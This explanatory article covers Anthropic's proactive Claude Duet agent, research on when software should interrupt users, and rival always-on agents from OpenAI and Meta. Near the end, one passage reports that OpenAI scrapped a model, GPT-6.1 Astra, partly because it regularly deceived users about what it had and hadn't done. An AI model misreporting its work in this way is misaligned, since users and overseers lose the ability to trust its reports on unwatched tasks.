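# Claude Duet's morning brief and background monitoring

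## What Claude Duet is and what makes an assistant proactive

Claude Duet is an app from the AI company Anthropic in which its AI model, Claude, starts work without waiting for a request. It sends the user a short brief each morning, looks through the user's email, calendar and other connected accounts every few hours, and otherwise writes only when it judges that something needs attention. Most earlier AI assistants were prompt-driven, meaning they did nothing until the user sent a message. Duet is a proactive agent, meaning it decides when to start work or send a message, within limits the user has set.

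Anthropic opened Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview, an early release to a limited group that lets the developer see how people use the product and where it fails. It runs as a standalone app on iOS and Android and on the claude.ai website. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), it is intended for professionals and small business owners with too much going on to keep up with. At launch, the waitlist was for people in the United States who already paid for Claude's Pro or Max plan, both subscriptions for individuals. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) that invitations went out in waves and that the Team and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy, had no access at first. Duet costs nothing extra, but it shares a usage limit (the amount of Claude use a subscription allows in a given period) with the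 rest of Claude, so its background work leaves less for the user's own chats.

On 25 November, Anthropic extended the preview to India, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan, according to *Anthropic Brings Its Always-On AI Agent Claude Duet to India* (Faisal, 2026). In India, the company also added a public beta for Team customers and a private beta for Enterprise customers.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, advertises the app with an example in which everything goes right. The sample customer runs a chain of cafés and gets a morning brief of five items, one of which is a health permit for a new branch in Chicago. Duet has already filled in the county's form and asks the owner to approve the $640 fee. Once the owner approves, Duet pays and asks the county for an inspection date. After the brief, according to the page, the app "goes quiet until something needs you".

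### Model, agent, connector, virtual machine

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise a contract or write code. Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, on 22 September. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) rate this model level with the company's Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and put its running cost 40% below that of Opus 5. Cost matters more here than for a chatbot, because a program that reads accounts throughout the day uses the model even when the user has asked for nothing.

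A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools. The model writes out a step, such as a search of the inbox, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step, and this repeats until it determines that the task is complete.

Many of Duet's tools are connectors, which let Claude read from another service, such as Gmail or the accounting program QuickBooks, and in some cases act in it. The Microsoft 365 connector, for example, could only search and read until July 2026, when Anthropic added tools that let Claude draft and send email, change calendar events and edit files. Access to Microsoft's chat program, Teams, stayed read-only. Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins (add-on packages) for Duet, and apps that a user has already connected to Claude carry over to it.

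A cloud virtual machine is a computer that exists as software on a server in a data centre and otherwise behaves like an ordinary one. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* that Duet works through such a machine and a web browser on it. Duet can therefore prepare things overnight while the user's phone and laptop are off, which an assistant running only on the laptop could not do.

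The user sees little of how Duet works. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) compares using Duet to messaging a teammate. The user writes or talks to it in one continuous thread, and it returns finished documents, spreadsheets or slides for review. The preview version cannot show the user its browser.

### What can start an assistant's work

A prompt-driven assistant starts working when the user prompts it, while a proactive agent can start in several ways, which differ in how much the agent has to work out for itself.

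*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three triggers that prompt an agent to look for work nobody explicitly requested. The first is a request from the user. For example, the café owner asks for help with a slide deck for investors, and while working on it the agent notices that the folder of supporting documents lacks a lease. The second is an outside event, such as an email from a client who wants to change a contract. The third is the agent's own initiative, when it starts a review without a request or event to see whether anything turns up.

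The trigger affects what the agent finds. An agent that searches only while the user is asking for something will find needs close to that task, but it will miss the permit that nobody has mentioned for two weeks. A review can catch the permit, but every review uses computing power, even when there is nothing to find, and in Duet that counts toward the subscriber's shared usage limit.

A fourth case, which Oh and colleagues do not list separately, is the clock. A lot of software starts work at a set time, such as seven in the morning. The clock differs from an outside event because the agent learns nothing about the user's affairs from the time alone, whereas an email from a client is some evidence that the client wants something.

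In practice the kinds mix. If a client's email arrives at 10:05 and starts the agent immediately, the email is the trigger. If the agent finds the same email at noon, during a check that runs every few hours, the schedule started the program and the email gave the agent a reason to act. Knowing what started the program is not enough to tell whether the agent exercised any judgement, which also requires knowing what the user had fixed in advance.

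### Speaking first and making a decision

Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". That is close to the everyday meaning, but it is awkward to apply when the user makes a request well before the assistant acts. Someone who sets a reminder on Monday for Friday has made an explicit request, though not on Friday. Someone who signs up for a daily brief has requested it without saying what it should contain.

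A definition from September 2026 deals with such cases more exactly. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, measure initiative against what the user has already specified, which they write as $\iota_t$ (the Greek letter iota, at time *t*). The specification may be a request the user has just made or an automation rule from long before. It may fix an action completely, state only a loose aim, or be empty. An action other than silence is then a proactive intervention if it meets all of these conditions:

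- The system itself introduces something that the specification does not entail. This may be an opportunity to help, a moment to act, a subgoal, a step to gather information, or a commitment to do something in the outside world.
- The system had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply completing the specified task.
- It selected the action from its beliefs about what the user wants, what the situation is and what would follow.
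- Its objective includes a benefit that the user endorses, or a benefit to a task they share.

A timer goes off without a new request, but it makes no proactive decision because the user's rule fully determined when it would go off. Tang and colleagues also exclude choices about wording or how to search when the user has already requested the content. Proactivity doesn't require memory or complex planning. These may help a system better guess what the user needs, but a system can have both and still wait for instructions.

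The same survey describes each action as a bundle of three choices:

$$a_t = (m_t, z_t, \ell_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the mode (*silent*, *ask*, *assist* or *act*); $z_t$ is the content, such as a particular question, draft or payment; and $\ell_t$ is the delivery, meaning the channel and the accompanying explanation. This notation is useful for Duet because a single message can contain both a part the user fixed beforehand and a part the agent chose.

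If Duet sends the morning brief at a fixed hour, sending it is no more proactive than an alarm clock going off. Duet doesn't choose when to send the brief and can't skip it that morning.

It is harder to say whether the brief's contents are proactive. Some of what Anthropic puts in its sample brief seems to go beyond the user's request. Customers of the café chain received 27 wrong orders over a weekend, and Duet has drafted the refunds. A request for "the most important items" does not entail drafting refunds. Duet added that subgoal itself and could have left it out, so the drafts clearly meet the first two conditions. Picking five items out of fifty is a borderline case, because a user who signed up for the most important items has arguably already requested that selection. It is closer to a proactive decision when the brief raises a matter the user did not know existed.

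The fixed hour still has some evidence in its favour. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios, some in which an agent's unrequested help competed with work in progress and others in which the agent did the work during the user's inactive hours. Participants were willing to accept the competing help 26.7% of the time, even though it was correct, and the off-hours help 97.8% of the time, even though the output needed revision the next morning. The gap is very large, though it might shrink in real use, since participants only read about the agent. It favours the pattern in Anthropic's sample, where the investor deck is time-stamped 5:48 a.m. and the owner hears about it in the brief.

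A message at noon is the clearest candidate for a proactive decision, because Duet chooses when to send it. Suppose a client returns a contract at 11:40 with new payment terms, and Duet tells the owner at 12:00. The owner installed an app that promises to send a message when something needs attention, but that promise is too general to settle whether this contract is worth an interruption today. Duet decided that it was, when it could have held the news for the next brief.

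Whether the noon message also meets the condition about beliefs depends on how Duet decided to send it. A filter that forwarded every email containing the word "contract" would produce the same message at the same minute, but it would be a preset rule, like the timer. Anthropic says it built Duet to judge what needs the user and what can wait. If so, the message meets the condition. The owner could not tell from one message whether Duet was using judgment or a filter, though a few weeks of messages might make it obvious.

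Under the same definition, some of Duet's more impressive work is not proactive. A user can ask for a sales forecast, leave, and come back to a finished spreadsheet. Duet worked alone, but the user chose both the goal and the time. Working unsupervised is different from taking the initiative, and the single line at noon about payment terms took initiative but hardly any unsupervised work. An approval request, in which Duet proposes an action and waits for consent, is usually not a proactive decision either. Pogorelec reports that payments require approval every time, so Duet is following a rule when it asks before paying the $640. If the owner had not asked it to fill in the county's form, Duet took the initiative earlier, when it did that.

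The definition of a proactive intervention covers only actions other than silence, so Duet makes none on a day when it checks the accounts several times and finds nothing worth a message. Tang and colleagues would still call it a proactive agent, because it repeatedly chooses between speaking and staying silent.

That choice can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm interrupts the user about something that did not need them. Anthropic's own sample contains a possible example, in which Duet mentions that the installation of an espresso machine has slipped to 10 November, adds that the schedule still works, and asks for nothing. The owner can read that remark in a second or two during a conversation about the new branch, but it would be hard to justify as a separate notification in the middle of a meeting. A miss is a failure to tell the user in time about something that did need them. The first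 item in the sample brief is a job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 p.m. that day. If news of that deadline had arrived at 11 a.m. and Duet had saved it for the next day's brief, the candidate might have been gone by the time the owner read it. Dotson notes that the preview version may make such mistakes by misreading a thread or misjudging what is urgent.

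## When should software interrupt? Research from 1999 to 2024

An assistant can't be certain which items matter to the user, so its designers have to decide how likely an item must be to matter before the assistant writes about it. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but makes the assistant miss more. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, gave a way to calculate the threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) restates Horvitz's method for AI agents that write code and lists staying silent as one of the actions an agent can choose.

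### LookOut: act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that ran alongside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment because of it. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier could keep learning from a record of which messages led the user to open the calendar.

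When the probability that the user wanted an appointment was low, LookOut did nothing. When it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in as much of the appointment as it could, leaving the user to correct and save it. In between, it asked whether the user wanted help. Asking is the best choice only when the probability is in this middle range, because a question bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar window does but adds a step for someone who wants the appointment.

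Much of the design was meant to limit the trouble caused by wrong guesses. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew after a while. If it failed to offer help when the user wanted it, the user could start it with little more than a click on an icon. To decide when LookOut should make its offer, Horvitz timed how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

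Horvitz gives no figures for how often people welcomed those offers, so the paper is much better evidence for the reasoning than for how well the program worked.

### Calculating the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an item matters to the user. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct choices cost nothing. Software that interrupts pays $C_F$ only if the item turns out not to matter, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_F$. Software that stays silent pays $C_M$ only if the item does matter, so its expected cost is $pC_M$. Interrupting is cheaper when

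$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Horvitz sets this out in terms of utilities, which measure how good each outcome is, but the comparison is the same.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9. (All the harm values in this example are illustrative and are not Duet's.) The threshold for interrupting is then 1/(1+9), or 10%. At exactly 10%, interrupting and staying silent do equal harm on average, because nine out of ten interruptions would be false alarms and a single miss does as much harm as nine false alarms.

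The threshold also depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is deep in other work. If that raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%. A user in a rush may lose more from a miss. If the harm of a miss rises from 9 to 19 while that of a false alarm stays at 1, the threshold drops to 5%. The threshold can change like this even when the email is identical, so a system that rates the importance of messages but can't detect whether the user is in a meeting lacks much of the information the calculation needs.

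### Adding a brief

LookOut's middle option was to ask the user. An assistant that sends a daily brief can also hold the item until the next brief. Suppose we assign a loss of 0.1 to a needless line in the brief, which the user only has to skim past, and a loss of 2 to delaying an item that matters. The expected loss from holding the item is $0.1(1-p) + 2p$, which gives the following comparison.

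| Probability that the item matters | Say nothing | Hold for the brief | Interrupt now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.99 | Say nothing |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Brief |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Brief |
| 50% | 4.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | Interrupt |

Silence and the brief have the same expected loss when $9p = 0.1 + 1.9p$, which gives a $p$ of about 1.4%. The brief and an interruption have the same expected loss when $0.1 + 1.9p = 1 - p$, which gives a $p$ of about 31%. So it is best to say nothing when $p$ is below 1.4%, use the brief when it is between 1.4% and 31%, and interrupt when it is higher.

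A brief changes the right decision for a lot of items. An item with a 20% chance of mattering can wait for the brief, when it would otherwise justify an interruption. One with a 5% chance gets a line in the brief, though without one it would never have reached the user.

This depends on the delay being fairly harmless. For an item like the job candidate's deadline in Anthropic's sample brief, a day's delay may be as bad as a miss, which costs 9. In that case the brief helps no more than silence does, and it still costs a little when the item turns out not to matter. The choice is then between silence and interruption, and the cut-off is again a 10% chance that the item matters. With the other costs unchanged, the brief can be the best option only if the delay costs less than 8.1. An assistant therefore has to estimate when an item stops being useful as well as how likely it is to matter,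 and an error about the deadline can lead it to choose the wrong option for an important item.

The formula needs values for how disruptive interruptions are, and these are hard to determine. LookOut had defaults, but users could enter their own values or just set the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. The formula also treats each interruption separately, though the tenth of the day may well be more annoying than the first.

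### What interruptions cost people

Experiments give some idea of how much harm a false alarm does, but they measure it in annoyance or minutes lost, which are hard to compare with losing a job candidate.

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step began and ended. From this they predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be between two steps that most viewers recognised, such as after finishing a correction, and the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while typing. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised short films and searched the web for publications. Each student did every kind of task four times, once without interruption and once each with interruptions at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment and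 a random moment. The interruption was a full-screen window with a paragraph of news, for which the student had to pick a headline.

Students rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, and their frustration 49% higher. They also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it chose the best moment. The timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students got back to them.

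These differences are large for such a simple change, but they compare the best moment with the worst. Most software without a model of the task would interrupt at a moment closer to random, and only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant between the best and random moments. The film task also exaggerates the effect, since a full-screen window hides the film, while a banner on a phone would disrupt less.

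Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people who were interrupted finished their work faster but reported more stress. They had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager answering a dozen emails at a time. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, participants took 22.8 minutes when nobody interrupted them, and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes when someone did, depending on whether the questions concerned the same subject as the emails. They made no more errors, though they wrote somewhat shorter replies. But their reported stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration and effort also rose. The researchers suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. If that is right,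 a company that judged an assistant only by how quickly employees finished their work could miss most of the harm.

In real offices, people take much longer to return to their work. *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) recorded the computer use of 27 developers, managers, researchers and administrators for two weeks. Email alerts arrived about four times an hour, and after 41% of them people switched to their email within 15 seconds. On average, they spent nine and a half minutes on the email and whatever else they opened before returning to any of the programs they had left. After an immediate response, they then took more than 16 minutes to fully resume the earlier work.

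Not all of that time can be attributed to the alert. Some of it went on other email that people would have had to read anyway, and those who waited before responding took about as long to resume their work as those who switched at once. The study also had no comparison group working without alerts. It does show that an alert can set off a chain of other activity, so the few seconds needed to read a notification are a poor estimate of how much it disrupts work.

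The closest human evidence on holding updates for a brief comes from phone notifications. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to get their notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day or never. Over two weeks, those who got them three times a day reported less stress, better mood and more control over their phones than those who got them as usual. Those who got none had few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out.

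That supports batching over both constant alerts and silence, with some reservations. Participants rated themselves and knew which schedule they were on. Fitz and colleagues analysed only those who completed at least three-quarters of the daily surveys, which left out another 108 people. Participants could also open any app to look for something urgent. A brief that leaves items out requires more trust, because the user may not know there is anything to look for.

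### The Office Assistant

In January 1997, before Horvitz's paper, Microsoft shipped Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated helper whose best-known character was a paperclip called Clippy. Designers remember it as a failure, and the former Office executive Steven Sinofsky calls it a "failed feature" in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*.

Horvitz had worked on the research behind the Assistant. According to his project page, *Lumiere Project*, the prototypes used the user's background, recent actions, the state of the program and the words of any typed question to estimate what help the user needed. The product did less. Salon (1997) reported that the publicity promised help before the user asked for it, while Horvitz played down how much intelligent work the Assistant could do. It guessed a question's topic from the probabilities attached to keywords, and could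 occasionally offer tips.

One idea from its development shows why unrequested help is much harder. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a user who had clicked Print, cancelled and clicked Print again should be able to click on the character and get help with printing. Printing is a sensible guess because the click on the character is strong evidence that the user wants help. Without that click, the same actions could just mean that the user noticed a typo before printing.

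The threshold formula suggests that this kind of software should rarely offer help unprompted. A user who needs help with printing can open the help menu, so a miss does little harm. If a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, the software should offer help only when the user is more likely than not to want it. An experienced user will seldom be that likely to want help. Clippy's history supports taking the harm of false alarms seriously at least as much as it supports the conclusion often drawn from it, that people dislike proactive software.

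### Proactive language models in 2024

LookOut could recognise only one kind of need. A language model can suggest help with nearly anything, so it has many more chances to interrupt. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how well the models of the time could detect when users wanted help.

The researchers recorded people's keyboard and mouse use, the web pages they visited and the programs they worked in, then used a language model to turn the logs into short descriptions. This produced 233 real events for the test. For training, they generated another 6,790 events by having OpenAI's GPT-4o simulate people coding, writing or going about daily life. After each event, an agent could propose a task or stay silent, but it could not save a suggestion for later.

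To find out which proposals people would want, Lu and colleagues collected suggestions from nine language models and kept five for each event. Three annotators accepted or rejected each one, or rejected them all if the event gave no sign that the user needed anything, and the majority decided. These 1,760 judgements couldn't cover every new proposal, so the researchers used most of them to train a model to judge in the annotators' place. It agreed with the annotators on 92% of the 120 judgements they had held back. Without this training, GPT-4o approved every unneeded offer in the sample.

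The trained judge then scored the agents. In the table, precision is the share of an agent's proposals that the judge accepted. Recall is the number of accepted proposals divided by the sum of accepted proposals and times the agent stayed silent when the user needed help. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
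| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.5% | 37.3% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 45.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 44.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2-7B after training on the simulated events | 100% | 49.8% | 66.5% |

Unwanted offers were by far the most common error. Most of the models almost never stayed silent when someone needed help, but mainly because they offered help constantly. Judging by its scores, GPT-4o mini kept quiet at only about three events in the whole test. Even the best model, a small open one that Lu and colleagues trained for the purpose, made as many unwanted offers as welcome ones. Lu and colleagues call the share of rejected proposals the false-alarm rate. This is slightly broader than the usual meaning because it includes offers of the wrong help to someone who did need something.

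In one logged example, a user opens a browser tab, switches to a code editor and then does nothing for a moment. Within about seven seconds, the agent has offered to review the user's search history, open a terminal and help with the coding. All three offers were marked as rejected.

If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, being right half the time would be excellent, because interrupting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 10%. But few people would lose much by having to open their own terminal. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm either error does. It counts an unwanted offer during a pause the same as one in the middle of a difficult sentence, and it records annotators' opinions of a written description, whereas Adamczyk and Bailey measured the annoyance of people who were actually trying to work.

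The models' instructions already told them to offer help only when necessary, but this was only a partial fix. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the judge's opinion of a draft proposal before it decided whether to make the offer, the share of rejected offers fell from 52% to 45%, but recall dropped from 98% to 57% and F1 got worse. GPT-4o mini also made far fewer offers, but its F1 improved. It may be better to have a separate program decide when to speak. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* that this approach raised F1 for all 14 language models they tried on the same benchmark.

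## From prompts to background work, September 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI avoided much of the problem of when to interrupt users by letting ChatGPT contact them unprompted only once a day. On 25 September 2025, it released a preview of Pulse, which did research overnight and produced a set of short illustrated cards by morning. By the time Anthropic opened Duet thirteen months later, Meta and OpenAI were offering agents that kept working through the day and wrote to users when they found something. Most products released in between did less. They started at a set time or when an email arrived, and the user had usually told them what to do.

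### ChatGPT Pulse and the argument for speaking first

Pulse ran on a schedule each night, and ChatGPT chose most of the topics. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse drew on users' past chats, saved memories and feedback, as well as their Gmail and Google Calendar if they allowed it. It might suggest a quick dinner, draft a meeting agenda or remind someone to buy a birthday present. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked about it. Only subscribers to Pro, OpenAI's most expensive plan for individuals, could use the preview.

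OpenAI justified Pulse by arguing that a chatbot that waits for questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". Its best example came from Isaac Seiler, a student who had been using ChatGPT to plan time off during a grant in Taiwan. Pulse then suggested planning around the dates when train tickets go on sale, an idea Seiler said would never have come up otherwise.

OpenAI chose that example, and its student trial also suggests the opposite. Many students began to find Pulse useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. A user who does that is still prompting, but a day ahead. On its help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI asked for such requests by 10 p.m. so that it could try to include them the next morning.

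Writing for OpenAI in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo argued that AI could give everyone the support wealthy people have always had from assistants who know their preferences and anticipate their needs. The average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. Most agents still had to be told what to do, Simo wrote, and the breakthrough would come when assistants understood people's goals and helped without waiting for a prompt.

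The 20 hours are a poor guide to how much time a proactive agent could save. Much of that time presumably goes on cooking, cleaning and driving, which software can't do, and a prompt-driven assistant could do much of the remaining paperwork when asked. A proactive agent saves people from having to notice a task and remember to hand it over, and it can catch tasks nobody would have thought of. Noticing and remembering tasks takes up a much smaller share of the week, but it may matter more than the time involved, since a forgotten permit might take ten minutes to file and still delay a café's opening.

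The comparison with a human assistant also assumes good judgement. The best model in Lu and colleagues' 2024 test made as many unwanted offers as welcome ones, which few employers would tolerate for long from a human assistant.

### Claude on a schedule

Anthropic began on 24 November 2025 by letting Max subscribers schedule recurring tasks in Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude use the web browser. For example, a user could have Claude collect the same figures from a website every Monday. The same update let users approve a plan once and have Claude carry it out without asking again. With these changes, users had to be present less often, though they still chose every task.

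In December, Google Labs, which releases Google's experimental products, launched an agent called CC. IndiaNIC's *Productivity Tools* describes it as turning personal data from Google's Workspace apps into a daily digest. CC is closer to Duet's morning brief than Pulse was, because Pulse worked mainly from what people had told a chatbot. People's email and documents are more likely than their chatbot conversations to contain an invoice or deadline they have overlooked.

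Claude next took on larger jobs, which still began with a user's request. Anthropic released Cowork to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and to Pro subscribers four days later. Cowork applied the abilities of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to other office work. The user asked for a result, such as a report, and Cowork planned the steps and carried them out on the user's Mac, where it could access local files. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic presented this as a shift from conversation to delegation.

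Axios also raised the common complaint that AI tools make so many mistakes that correcting them takes more time than the tools save. Anthropic replied that Cowork used the same architecture as Claude Code, which software engineers wouldn't trust if they constantly had to fix its mistakes. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers can run a program and test it, while a wrong number in a sales report may go unnoticed for weeks. The difference matters more for background work, because nobody is watching the steps.

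On 25 February, Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, so these larger jobs could also start at set times. A subscriber could now ask for a summary of email and calendar at seven every weekday, which is already most of a morning brief. But Cowork still ran on the subscriber's computer, which had to be on at seven to produce the summary.

From 17 March, subscribers could give Cowork tasks and follow them from their phones in a single thread that carried on from day to day. Within a week, Claude could also operate the user's computer, opening files and clicking on the screen while the user was out. CIO Dive, a trade publication, gives the example of someone using a phone to have Claude export a pitch deck. The user started all of this work, but the thread also gave later products an obvious place for an assistant to message the user first.

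CIO Dive listed the phone feature among several attempts at autonomous agents that followed the release of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw checks for work on a timer and decides what, if anything, to do, which gives it far more discretion than a scheduled task with a fixed job. Duet's periodic checks follow the same pattern.

In April, Anthropic made Cowork generally available on Mac and Windows. On April 14, it added routines to Claude Code, so programmers could also set up repeatable jobs.

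### The end of Pulse and the move to monitoring

On 17 June 2026, less than nine months after launching Pulse, OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice that it was ending the feature and told them to use scheduled tasks instead. Pulse had not reached anyone below the Pro plan, though OpenAI had hoped to offer it to everyone.

OpenAI said it had found proactive features most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let the user steer. It also reported "strong engagement" with scheduled tasks after placing them alongside the cards in Pulse. The company gave no figures, and Pro subscribers may be unusually good at knowing what to ask for. Still, this is some evidence against the idea that people mainly want an assistant to choose for them.

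The replacement for Pulse left ChatGPT nearly as free as before, which weakens this point. OpenAI suggested that former Pulse users schedule a request for daily suggestions, based on their chats and emails, that they "might find useful or interesting". Such a request specifies little beyond the time, so ChatGPT still makes most of the choices that made Pulse proactive.

The same update added a feature closer to Duet's behaviour during the day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), users could set up tasks that searched the web or connected apps for changes and notified them only when there was something worth reporting. The tasks ran at most once an hour, and ChatGPT could pause them if the user seemed to have lost interest. The user chose what to watch, each check ran on a schedule, and the model decided whether to send a message about the result.

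That last decision is proactive under Tang and colleagues' definition, at least when the model judges what is "worth reporting". It has almost nothing to decide when the task is to report any flight under $300, but much more when the task is to report important news about a competitor. In the second case, a user who gets no message for a week can't easily tell whether there was no important news or the model was too strict.

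Other products began to respond to events. On 23 June, Anthropic released Claude Tag, which puts Claude in an organisation's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. Colleagues can give Claude work by mentioning it by name, and Quartz (2026) reported that it can also monitor a channel and act on its own. On 25 August, OpenAI began letting subscribers start tasks through webhooks, messages that one service sends another when something changes. A new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or a change to code on GitHub could now start a ChatGPT task. In one of OpenAI's examples, a client gives feedback in Slack and ChatGPT drafts the next steps.

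Events have an advantage when time is short, because a webhook can start the agent within moments of a message arriving. But the agent then has to consider every message. If someone gets 100 emails a day, the agent would start 100 times, mostly for nothing, unless a filter that uses less compute screened the emails first. The user also has to think of the trigger beforehand, so OpenAI's original complaint about prompts, that people can only ask for what they know about, applies to webhooks too.

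Between these two releases, on 7 July, Anthropic began letting Cowork run on its servers, starting with Max subscribers. Scheduled tasks now ran even if all of the user's devices were off, but the change added no new ways to start Claude's work.

### Muse and Dots

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that starts from a user's goal, such as selling a car, lowering a bill or following a training plan. Muse works out the steps and keeps working after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before it sends an email or buys something.

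Muse can also start work without being given a goal. In Meta's example, it turns a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. This guess is more likely to be wrong than most of those Anthropic advertises for Duet. People save many recipes they never cook, whereas an unpaid invoice nearly always needs attention. But an unwanted grocery list does little harm if Muse doesn't send a notification about it.

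At launch, Muse was available to adults in the United States, who could message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Like Duet, it runs on a virtual machine in the cloud.

Eight days later, Anthropic began merging Cowork with ordinary chat. Pro and Max subscribers no longer had to choose between asking Claude a question and handing it a project, and their connectors, skills and past tasks carried over. Users still had to start the work, but after the merger one account held nearly everything an assistant would need to look for work by itself.

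OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, grouped them with OpenClaw, Muse and Grok Bots as agents that remember their context and keep working over time. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to the Japanese version, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can call or text their Dot, or reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. OpenAI promises that Dots will sometimes deliver finished work before the user thinks to ask.

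The journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot from OpenAI and was more impressed by it than by the other agents he had used, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). His Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answered questions from a bookkeeper. To help fill in an insurance broker's document, it found his lease, looked through city websites and checked budget files. This limited testing by one person is good evidence that such an agent can finish fiddly office work, but much weaker evidence about whether it picks the right moment to speak.

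The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. When nobody is watching the work, a false report that a task is finished could do more damage than needless notifications, because the user would have no reason to check.

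### How the three agents differ

Duet opened on 21 October, six weeks after Muse and three weeks after Dots. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) suggests that the launch may have been partly defensive. Even people who prefer Claude might turn first to an assistant that already has access to their email and calendar, and Anthropic could then lose their daily business.

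| | Muse | Dots | Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts its work | A goal from the user, then changes that affect it; its own suggestions | A request or standing assignment; its own search for ways to help | A request; the morning brief; its own checks of connected accounts every few hours |
| Daily brief | None in Meta's launch announcement | Users can schedule one in ChatGPT | Every morning |
| Intended users | Adults in the US, later also Canada, mostly for personal tasks | Paying ChatGPT users, with an early focus on work | Professionals and small business owners, by invitation |
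| Cost | Free for most uses; paid plans for heavier use | For personal accounts, from $100 a month at launch and $20 since 2 December | Included in Claude Pro and Max during the preview; later price not announced |

The brief is the clearest difference between Duet and Muse or Dots. Users of those two can presumably ask for a daily summary, but Duet sends one to everybody. This gives Duet a regular place to mention items that don't justify interrupting the user.

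The trigger for the work is harder to compare, because the same message can come from very different instructions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes a user asking a Dot to keep watching an internet bill, after which it flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* uses almost the same example but presents it as something the Dot catches for the user, so the Dot may have chosen what to watch.

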